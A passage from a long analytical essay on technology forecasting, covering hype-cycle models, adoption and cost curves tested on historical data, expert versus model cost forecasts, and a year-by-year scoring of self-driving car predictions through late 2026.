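*Sociological Cycles* (2023) produces swings differently. Promoters of a technology claim more success than it delivers, and people react to the gap only after it has built up. If promoters claim 100 each month and the technology delivers 40, the accumulated gap is 60 after one month and 600 after ten. The model treats this like an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor, in which current swings back and forth. Real success stays a fixed fraction of claimed success, so it doesn't catch up in this model either.

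Other models include technological progress, which produces a recovery. In *Modeling Hype*, people's expectations follow the performance they perceive, and the media amplify them. Adoption funds further development, which improves the technology until it nears a limit. In early runs, expectations overshot, adoption slowed after the disappointment, and it recovered as the technology improved. The depth and timing of the trough depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how slowly people adjusted their expectations and how fast developers learned. The model has yet to be calibrated against industry data, so for now it shows that these assumptions can produce this pattern, but not that the pattern is common.

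*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) simulates technologies that grow, level off and influence one another through a network. A stalled technology can begin a second rise when others have developed far enough. Video calling is a plausible real example, since it had to wait for fast home connections. In the model, when technologies grow fast but spread their benefits slowly, they all stagnate sooner and at a lower level than when growth is slow and spreading is fast.

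*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* builds the curve from research papers and patents. The number of papers published each year on a new topic follows a bell curve. Patents start later, and their yearly number follows the total number of papers published so far, so it rises to a plateau. The sum of the two yearly numbers looks like a hype cycle if the delay before patenting is long enough.

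The delay needed to produce a dip depends on the relative heights of the two curves, but papers and patents have no common unit. The model sets the peak for papers at 1 and the plateau for patents at 0.5. With those heights, its formulas give a dip only if the delay is long enough for research to grow more than eightfold at its initial rate. If the number of papers doubles every two years at first, the delay must be longer than six years. If the peak and plateau were equal, the delay would have to be longer than four years, enough time for fourfold growth.

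The best-documented test of this model used more than 8,000 papers and about 20,000 patents on organic light-emitting diodes, the materials behind many phone screens. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. The papers peaked and the patents levelled off, roughly as the model predicts, but the delay was shorter than predicted and the dip, known as the trough of disillusionment, did not appear.

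### What a rebound is worth as evidence

*A Tetration Distribution* (2026) gets a peak, a dip and a rise from a formula with one adjustable number, and compares the result to the hype cycle and a popular drawing of how confidence changes with knowledge. The formula does not model investors, engineers or newspapers. Many different processes can produce a shape this simple, so seeing it in the data does little to identify which one produced it.

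Suppose that half of a group of technologies are improving and the other half have stalled. If press coverage falls and then rises again for 60 percent of the improving technologies and 5 percent of the stalled ones, a technology whose coverage rebounds has a 92 percent chance of being an improving one, up from 50 percent without that information. If coverage also rebounds for 40 percent of the stalled technologies, the chance is only 60 percent. The simulations don't show which case is closer to the truth. But expectations in the opinion pool rise again with no progress at all, which is a reason to think that the share of stalled technologies that rebound is well above zero.

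The opinion pool produces a peak and a crash without any facts about the technology, so a crash is poor evidence that the technology is bad. A lasting recovery is better evidence of its quality, because the models that produce one include some form of real progress, whether in the technology itself, in neighbouring technologies or in accumulated knowledge. But none of them rules out that enthusiasm alone could produce a lasting recovery.

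A dot's progress along a hype cycle is weaker evidence than a rebound in press coverage. Press coverage can take any shape, but analysts can only place a dot somewhere on Fenn's line. A technology that keeps moving forward will pass through the peak, the trough and the slope in that order, even if its sales grew steadily. The chart can't show technologies that took another route, though Fenn calls it "a mirror held up to reality". A buyer who sees a dot move from the trough to the slope should ask its owner what changed. More users would be evidence of progress, but more Google searches could come from the kind of excitement that fills the opinion pool.

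## Adoption and cost curves tested on past data

A forecaster with several years of data on a technology's price or number of users can fit a curve to the data and estimate the figure for any later year. Nobody has to agree on where to place the technology on a chart. The method is also easy to check. A forecaster can fit the curve to data up to 1995, for example, and compare the forecast with what happened next. This is called a back-test, or hindcast. A single 34-year price series allows several hundred back-tests, so researchers can score thousands of forecasts without waiting years for the results.

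### Two curves for adoption

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology in year t, and L is the ceiling where that share levels off. The parameter k is the growth rate while adoption is still tiny, and t0 is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling. The S-curve component of the hype cycle has roughly this shape.

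Under the formula, adoption grows at a rate of k(1 − f/L). With k = 0.3, it grows by about 35 percent a year at first, about 16 percent a year at half its ceiling, and hardly at all near the ceiling.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 that adds a reason for the growth. Some people buy a new product on their own initiative, and others buy it because they see other people using it:

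new adopters in a year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever adopt the product, and N is the number who already have, so M − N people are left. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that each of them adopts this year without influence from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much a person's chance of adopting rises with N/M, the share who have already adopted.

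A hypothetical product with M = 1,000, p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 has 20 buyers in its first year. Sales are 54 a year once 100 people have it and 110 a year once 500 do. They fall to 38 a year once 900 people have it, because few people are left to persuade. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with k equal to q.

Whether adoption follows either curve depends partly on what people count. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito collected data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that technologies don't spread along a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. The number of telephone calls, for example, can keep growing after every household has a telephone.

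### Why early data can't show the ceiling

Suppose 1 percent of possible users have a technology and k is 0.3. If the ceiling is 10 percent, adoption grows at 0.9k, or 0.27 a year. If the ceiling is 100 percent, it grows at 0.99k, or 0.297 a year. The second technology will end up ten times as widespread as the first, but its growth rate today is only about a tenth higher.

The forecaster doesn't know k either, which makes the problem worse. A ceiling of 10 percent with k = 0.33 gives a growth rate of 0.297 today, the same as a ceiling of 100 percent with k = 0.30. These two curves also have almost identical pasts:

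| Year | Adoption if the ceiling is 10% and k = 0.33 | Adoption if the ceiling is 100% and k = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years ago | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Today | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| In 5 years | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| In 10 years | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| In 20 years | 9.9% | 80.3% |

Choosing between the curves would have required a survey that measured adoption five years ago to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, and hardly any surveys are that precise.

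The fitting software still returns a ceiling, but that ceiling is often wrong. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined three patterns in published estimates of the Bass model and similar models. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of the data. The estimated imitation coefficient tends to fall as researchers add later years. It also tends to be lower when the estimated ceiling is higher, which is the trade-off in the table, where the lower ceiling needs the higher k. A company that relies on such a fit is therefore likely to conclude that its market is nearly full, regardless of when it fits the curve.

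Simulations can measure the error in estimated ceilings because the researcher knows the true ceiling. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) generated 10,000 artificial adoption histories from a logistic curve with random noise, then fitted logistic curves to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate was about 40 percent of that ceiling, even though the fitted curve was the same type as the one that produced the data. The underestimate persisted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve. Nonlinear least squares, a standard fitting method, gave a closer median of about 70 percent, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

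Wagenvoort sees this as a statistical basis for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The bias explains only the long-run underestimation, since the fitted curves match the early years well.

Forecasters can't multiply every estimated ceiling by the same correction factor. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a 2002 follow-up to Van den Bulte and Lilien, found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the true curve is skewed. Wagenvoort's correction simulates many histories like the observed one, measures the average underestimate and divides by it. This works in simulations, but it needs strong assumptions about the noise and breaks down when the data are few and noisy.

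The Bass model can forecast poorly even over short periods. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted it to 33 quarters of data on household solar panels and forecast the next five quarters. The forecasts were off by 47 percent on average, compared with 16 percent for a model of how individual households decide whether to buy. Adoption was still at an early stage, and the data did not yet have the S-shape that the Bass equation needs.

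### Which law of progress forecasts costs best

Extending a cost trend doesn't require estimating a ceiling, and price records are often longer than adoption records. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. The records ran for 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

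The two best-known laws are Moore's and Wright's. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn from making things. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Differences in forecast accuracy were about ten times larger between technologies than between laws.

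Moore's and Wright's laws give similar results because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent every year, and the data fit both laws equally well. If production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to test the difference.

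William Nordhaus proposed a law that combines Moore's and Wright's. It fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. The law overfitted, meaning it was flexible enough to match accidents in the old data that didn't recur. A close fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a curve can forecast.

The back-tests make Wright's law look more accurate than it would be in practice, because they use historical production figures that a forecaster would have to estimate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assumes throughout that future production is known. A real forecast would add the error in estimating production to the error in the law.

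### Costs as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues used trend lines. Their forecast of solar electricity costs from data up to 2009 began with a sudden drop, because recent prices were above the long-run line and the method assumed they would return to it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) instead treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. If a shortage raises the price this year, the model forecasts declines from the higher price. On average, this gave more accurate forecasts than a trend line, especially over short periods.

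To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the past m years and extended it from the latest cost. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the error after T years is proportional to

T + T²/m

The T is there because a new shock arrives every year and none of them fades. The T²/m is there because the forecaster has estimated the drift from only m changes, and an error in the drift adds up every year. With ten past changes, the formula gives 7.5 at five years and 60 at twenty. (These figures are about 29 percent higher if the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks from the same ten changes.)

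For solar panels, whose yearly price shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the logarithm, this makes the typical error a factor of about 1.5 after five years and 3.2 after twenty. Panel prices have fallen by about 10 percent a year, so the central forecast is for a price about seven times lower in twenty years, and anything from two to 24 times lower would be unsurprising. That range is wide, but a buyer can still conclude that panels will probably be much cheaper.

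Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the prediction. The typical miss was therefore about 1.4 times as large as predicted, so error bars based on the simple formula would have been too narrow.

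They traced the gap to good and bad years coming in runs. When they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon. But they chose the strength of this carry-over, 0.63, to produce the match. The average they estimated from the separate price records was only 0.25, and they could reject that value from the distribution of errors. Fitting 20 horizons with one adjustable number is decent evidence for the model, but it is an easier test than fitting them with no adjustment.

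Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster without the full record could not have known which ones to remove. The results therefore show how well the method predicts the pace of improvement in technologies that do improve. Even for these, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

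Farmer and Lafond used 33 past price changes for solar panels to estimate a probability of about 5 percent that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt of capacity. Their trend implies a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030. Readers can calculate a Brier score for the 5 percent forecast once the 2030 price is known. Nagy and colleagues predicted that solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. Their forecast is less useful for scoring because the range describes an expected error and has no stated probability.

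### Experts against models

Instead of extending a price series, researchers can use expert elicitation, in which they interview or survey specialists and ask each for a range of future costs with probabilities attached. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected old elicitations for six energy technologies, used Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from the same years, and compared both with the costs observed in 2019.

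CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so well-calibrated ones should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. The experts' ranges to 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', which suggests that overconfidence was much of why the experts did worse.

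Both experts and models forecast costs that were too high for most of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector as governments adopted supportive policies. If so, several of the errors share one unexpected cause. The longest forecasts covered only ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

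In 2020, experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half as much as experts had predicted in a survey just five years earlier, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) back-tests a version of Wright's law on wind turbines and finds that its cost forecasts also tended to be too high. But 500 simulated histories in which the model was exactly right produced deviations of a similar size, so chance could explain the result.

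Specialists have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They list shared information, herding and vested interests as reasons for bias in expert opinion. In their data the cost of nuclear electricity was rising, so a plain trend line would at least have pointed upward.

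### Official forecasts of solar power

*Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly underestimated how much solar power the world would install. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* finds that energy-economy models in general have underestimated the growth of renewables and overestimated their costs. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many cost projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

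Small errors in a growth rate compound into large ones. If a technology grows by 30 percent a year and the forecaster assumes 15 percent, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.4 after ten years. The scenarios that the United Nations' climate panel collected for its sixth assessment seem to contain an error of this kind. According to Wagenvoort, the median scenario has solar producing 7.7 petawatt-hours (trillion kilowatt-hours) in 2050. Solar produced 1.9 in 2024, so reaching that figure by then would take growth of about 5 or 6 percent a year. Actual growth has been about 30 percent, and at that rate solar would pass that figure by about 2030.

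The usual defence is that these are scenarios, not predictions, and describe what would happen under stated policies and costs. This is a fair reply to a complaint about a single scenario, but a weaker one when a long series of errors runs in the same direction, because governments plan grids and budgets around these figures.

Critics remember solar because it grew so fast. Most of the climate panel's scenarios for wind in 2050 are above Wagenvoort's central forecast, so official modellers may not be too cautious about every technology.

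### S-curves tested since 2025

Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, tested adoption curves on eight technologies, including solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, in 39 countries. They combined six types of S-curve with different growth assumptions and lengths of past data into 72 variants, and back-tested these on 2012 to 2022. No variant was best everywhere, but those with the logistic curve scored lowest on average. A mixture that gave more weight to variants with better records was more accurate over 2017 to 2022 than any single variant. Solar panels, heat pumps and battery cars still tended to grow faster than the mixture's central forecast, while biogas tended to grow more slowly.

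In the largest test, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues compared the adoption curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves had very similar shapes. The best general description was a lopsided S-curve in which growth slows earlier than in the logistic curve. When adoption reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to 78 percent of its starting value, compared with 90 percent on the logistic curve.

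The method starts from the range of growth rates and noise found across the whole collection of technologies, then adjusts as a technology's own figures come in. Forecasts made when adoption had reached 5 percent of its eventual ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead. This is a good result, since adoption still has to grow 20-fold from that point. The Bass model performed poorly in the same tests.

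However, the 120 technologies are all successes. Wagenvoort and colleagues started with 1,362 data series and kept only technologies that had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceiling. They discarded many series because the data were poor or duplicated others, and a looser filter that kept 154 gave similar results. But neither set includes technologies that faded early, so the factor of two applies to technologies that will complete their S-curves, and a forecaster doesn't know whether a young technology will.

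The forecast ranges were also somewhat too narrow, so Wagenvoort and colleagues widened them by an amount estimated from the same back-tests. Leaving out one technology at a time barely changed this estimate. For solar power in 2050, their 90 percent range runs from about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of 85. The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom because solar's growth is still almost exponential, which makes its ceiling hard to estimate. Even with data from 120 other technologies, the thesis puts solar at anywhere between 0.3 and 14 percent of its eventual level.

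Another group of researchers doubts that a smooth curve suits renewable energy in individual countries. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) describes a first peak of growth followed by a long, steady phase with bursts and slowdowns. In back-tests, measures designed for these phases beat both fitted S-curves and extended year-on-year trends. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) also reports steady growth with pulses. Jakhmola told Labmate Online (*AI ‘time machine’ models wind and solar growth gap*) that changes in policy and infrastructure cause the bursts.

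If a country's subsidy ends and installations slow down, an S-curve fitted at that moment will show them nearing a ceiling. The forecast will then be too low if a new subsidy restarts growth. Bursts and slowdowns in different countries partly cancel out in a world total, which may be why smooth curves work better there.

### When a fitted curve beats judgement

Most of the successes in these tests come from series with many years of data in a constant unit. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of figures. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more past changes, from 4 up to 16, roughly as expected if the pace of improvement is stable. If the pace had drifted, the older data would have helped less or even made the forecasts worse.

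Cost curves depend on a constant unit, which is hard to find. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same now as it was in 1960, but televisions have improved, and a price series for them misses most of that improvement. AI trend lines have a similar problem when models become too good for a test and researchers replace it.

Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stock, yearly additions and market share as interchangeable measures of adoption. On a logistic curve, yearly additions peak when the total is only halfway to its ceiling, so someone who assumes growth is over when additions start to fall will miss about half of the technology's eventual users.

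Even with a good estimate of past learning, cost forecasts can differ widely. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. At the same learning rate, projected costs depend heavily on whether the model assumes that manufacturers learn from one another across countries and designs. A forecast that uses only one such model and gives narrow error bars leaves out what may be the largest uncertainty.

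Expert judgement is hardest to replace for technologies that are too new to have a record, which includes many entries on the left side of a hype cycle. Experts can still judge the traits of such technologies more reliably than they can predict a price for 2040. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customized, then projected costs from the past learning rates of technologies with similar traits. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The test covered only three technologies, all of which had survived long enough to have costs to compare.

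## Self-driving cars: predictions and outcomes year by year

In 2015 hardly anyone could ride in a self-driving taxi, so forecasters lacked the years of data that cost and adoption curves need. Forecasts of self-driving cars came instead from analysts' judgement, the companies building the cars and a few outsiders. Enough of their deadlines have passed to score the forecasts.

### Gartner's entry, 2014 to 2016

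In 2014 Gartner placed autonomous vehicles before the peak of inflated expectations, and in August 2015 it moved them to the peak (Gartner, 2015). Gartner labeled them 5 to 10 years from wide adoption, according to Business Insider's *Wide adoption of self-driving cars could be only 5 years away*, so Gartner expected them to become mainstream between August 2020 and August 2025.

Gartner conceded that the vehicles were "still embryonic". It made the move because all the major car companies were "putting autonomous vehicles on their near-term roadmaps", as quoted in KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015). Those roadmaps were the carmakers' own plans, so the chart probably reflected some of their optimism.

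A year later the entry was past the peak, and Gartner had lengthened its estimate of the time to mainstream use to more than 10 years, as City AM's *Driverless cars, artificial intelligence and blockchain* reported. This moved the earliest date for mainstream use from August 2020 to August 2026. A client who looked only at the dot, which almost never moves backwards, would have thought self-driving cars were a year closer.

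One journalist used a rough base rate to make a better forecast than the 2015 label. GamesBeat's *Here are the five most over-hyped technologies of 2015, according to Gartner* predicted that self-driving cars would take years to become reliable and that people would probably take decades to adopt them, because hybrids made up only 3 percent of car sales after 15 years. One comparison is weak evidence, but hybrids were easier to adopt, since they needed no new traffic laws and drivers used them like any other car.

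### Promises from the companies

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reprints a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025, some of them by the end of 2018, and none of the 18 has come true, even late.

A reader who gave each of the 18 predictions an 80 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.64, against 0.25 for answering 50 percent throughout. All 18 would fail about once in 262,000 tries if each had an independent 50 percent chance, but these outcomes were linked because every company needed to solve the same engineering problem. The failures are therefore closer to one large error that many executives shared. Brooks also chose the list to show how strong the hype was, so it probably contains more bold predictions than a random sample would.

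Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made newer promises with shorter deadlines. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double a fleet of about 30. He also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them in time. By December 2026 Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis across all its cities, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. If we count the whole fleet, Tesla therefore reached 500 at most a year late. Musk's pay package, which shareholders approved in 2025, includes a target of a million robotaxis, and 1,300 is about 0.1 percent of that.

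Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a better record with promises about the coming year. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. It also promised to double from five American cities to ten in 2026, which Brooks expected it to do, and it passed ten before September. It is behind schedule on a larger goal. In February 2026 Waymo said new investment would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, but by the end of October it had gone from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities. Promises like these are easier to keep than the ones from 2017 because Waymo already had working cars and mostly had to repeat in new cities what it had done in earlier ones.

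### What was on the road by late 2026

The first leader was Cruise, owned by General Motors. It ran a regular driverless service in the centre of San Francisco until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended the service late that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that skeptics had been right, because the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. Waymo kept operating, and less than three years later that verdict looks premature.

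Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which extended the trend to a million a week by early 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the actual figure in February 2026 was a little over 400,000. Rides doubled about every five months until April 2025 and about every 15 months after that. The forecast came from fitting an exponential to the first years of an adoption curve, and within a year it was more than double the actual figure.

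Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the peak in April. Between April and September, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and rides fell.

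Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor. The service had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In October Musk said the contest with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest". *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that he was comparing Tesla's best week there, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's weekly average for the spring, 406,000. Across the country, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week that spring, about seven times the 558,000 miles Tesla drove in its best week.

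In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and served more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. Its robotaxi revenue for the quarter was 119 million yuan, up 165 percent from a year earlier. Another Chinese company, WeRide, earns more than 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue abroad, according to *WeRide steigert den Umsatz auf 321,5 Mio. Yuan* (Dobler, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go began road tests in London in July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

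Driverless cars still account for a tiny share of travel. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four areas. ConsumerAffairs (2026) notes that human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, or about 4,400 for every Waymo mile. Waymo has since grown, driving 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Even if human drivers covered only about 11 billion miles that quarter, a twentieth of the earlier total, Waymo's share would have been under half a percent. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and at its spring pace Waymo would account for about 0.006 percent of them. Its share of trips must be similarly small, since its cars in California drove about eight miles per ride, including empty miles.

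### Three definitions of success

Gartner's two labels do well or badly depending on what we decide they were about.

| Definition of success | When it happened | Label of August 2015 (5 to 10 years) | Label of August 2016 (more than 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public can buy driverless rides in one major US city | By 2024 | Hit | Wrong, far too late |
| The same in ten US cities | Between February and August 2026 | Missed by a year at most | Wrong by six months at most |
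| Driverless cars cover 1% of the miles driven in the US | Not yet | Missed | Right so far |

If the 2015 label is read as an 80 percent chance, its Brier score is 0.04 under the first definition and 0.64 under the other two. The date for ten cities comes from *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), which reports that Waymo reached 14 cities on 2 September by adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

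The third definition is the closest to what Gartner meant, but it is still easier to meet, because Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at about 30 percent of the target audience. By that definition, the 2015 label was wrong and the 2016 correction to "more than 10 years" was good. But the corrected label has no end date, so it would also count as correct for a technology that never arrived.

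People also changed what they meant by a self-driving car. Brooks recalls that in 2018 they mostly meant a car a family could own and send wherever it liked, and that they now mean a taxi. By the older meaning, nobody has succeeded. Tesla says buyers may receive its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, by the end of 2026, but they won't be able to use it, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026).

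### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every January until 2050. He wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he did this because the hype had people believing that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. He dates the predictions with "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which for him means not before 2050. He adds comments beside the original predictions but never edits them.

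| Event in the US | Brooks's date | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of one major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | No earlier than 2025 | No such service, though Waymo's own cars have passed ten cities |
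| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities |
| A major city keeps parking and human drivers out of a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | Open |
| Electric cars reach 30% of car sales | No earlier than 2027 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 |

The first row is Brooks's worst miss, by about eight years. He concedes that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he described, but he doesn't count it as a plain miss, because people at a remote centre help the cars. In 2025 he added a category for such cases, called "hemming and hawing". He added it after the event and it softens his own miss, so someone else should probably score his predictions.

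Brooks's objection has substance, though. The industry defines level 4 automation as a car never needing a human to take over within a given area and in suitable weather. Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. Brooks cites a belief that a human helps Waymo's cars every few miles. The California data for the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, about one every 200 miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a car might request advice without stopping, but the only published count gives a much lower rate than the one Brooks cites.

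He is too hard on himself about electric cars. He now says he was "way too optimistic", but he predicted only that they would not reach 30 percent before 2027, and they almost certainly won't. He treats "no earlier than" as if it meant "around". The format is weaker than it looks because such a prediction fails only if the event comes early. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would look good for decades. Only the prediction about closing part of a city to human drivers has both an earliest and a latest date. None of the predictions has a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them.

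Brooks's remarks outside the tables have also been too pessimistic. In January 2024 he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be imminent. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion on capital investment, most of it on computing infrastructure for AI. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and that the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. By December the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas.

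He was more accurate about how fast services would spread. To beat his third prediction, Waymo would need to be open in 50 of the biggest cities by the end of 2027. It is open in 15 and has 15 more on its list, so it will probably fall short. He judges that his predictions held up pretty well and were a little too optimistic overall, but that judgment also covers his predictions about space travel and robots.

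### Why so many forecasts were early

Much of the difficulty is in rare events. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. At that rate, even a company with no such crashes would need about 14 million driverless miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were safer. Waymo took about ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, reaching that total in October 2018. An executive in 2017 could have had a video of an excellent demonstration and still had no way to know whether the car was safe enough to sell rides in.

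Odd situations cause problems even when nobody gets hurt. Brooks describes a delivery truck parked on his steep street in San Francisco with a nine-foot load hanging out the back. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and he stood in its way each time. He thinks any human driver would have understood and turned around. At 3.9 million miles a week, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about four times a week. Some situations affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at many of them. The staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

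Regulation slowed some companies, but it explains where robotaxis operate better than it explains when they arrived. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict such vehicles less than other states do. California's regulator did not approve Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026. But Texas had light rules all along, and Tesla still kept safety monitors in its Austin cars until about the summer of 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the cars then seemed to be running without them.

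Making money was also harder than the promises implied. A driverless taxi saves a wage, but it needs sensors, remote staff, cleaners and people to rescue it. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a customer left open. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of its miles in California carried no rider. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue works out at about 470 yuan (less than $70) per car per day, or somewhat more if its fleet grew during the quarter. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, but a business with these figures can grow only as fast as investors and lenders will fund it.

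The people who made the boldest predictions had something to sell. Brooks says that many Tesla buyers paid for its software because they expected their own cars to earn money as taxis soon. A chief executive who says "perhaps in 2030" sells less software and may raise less capital than one who says "next year", and when the date slips, the buyers have already paid. Some executives surely believed what they said, but because their rivals were making similar predictions, doubting the date in public would have cost them money.

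### Slow capability, then slow deployment

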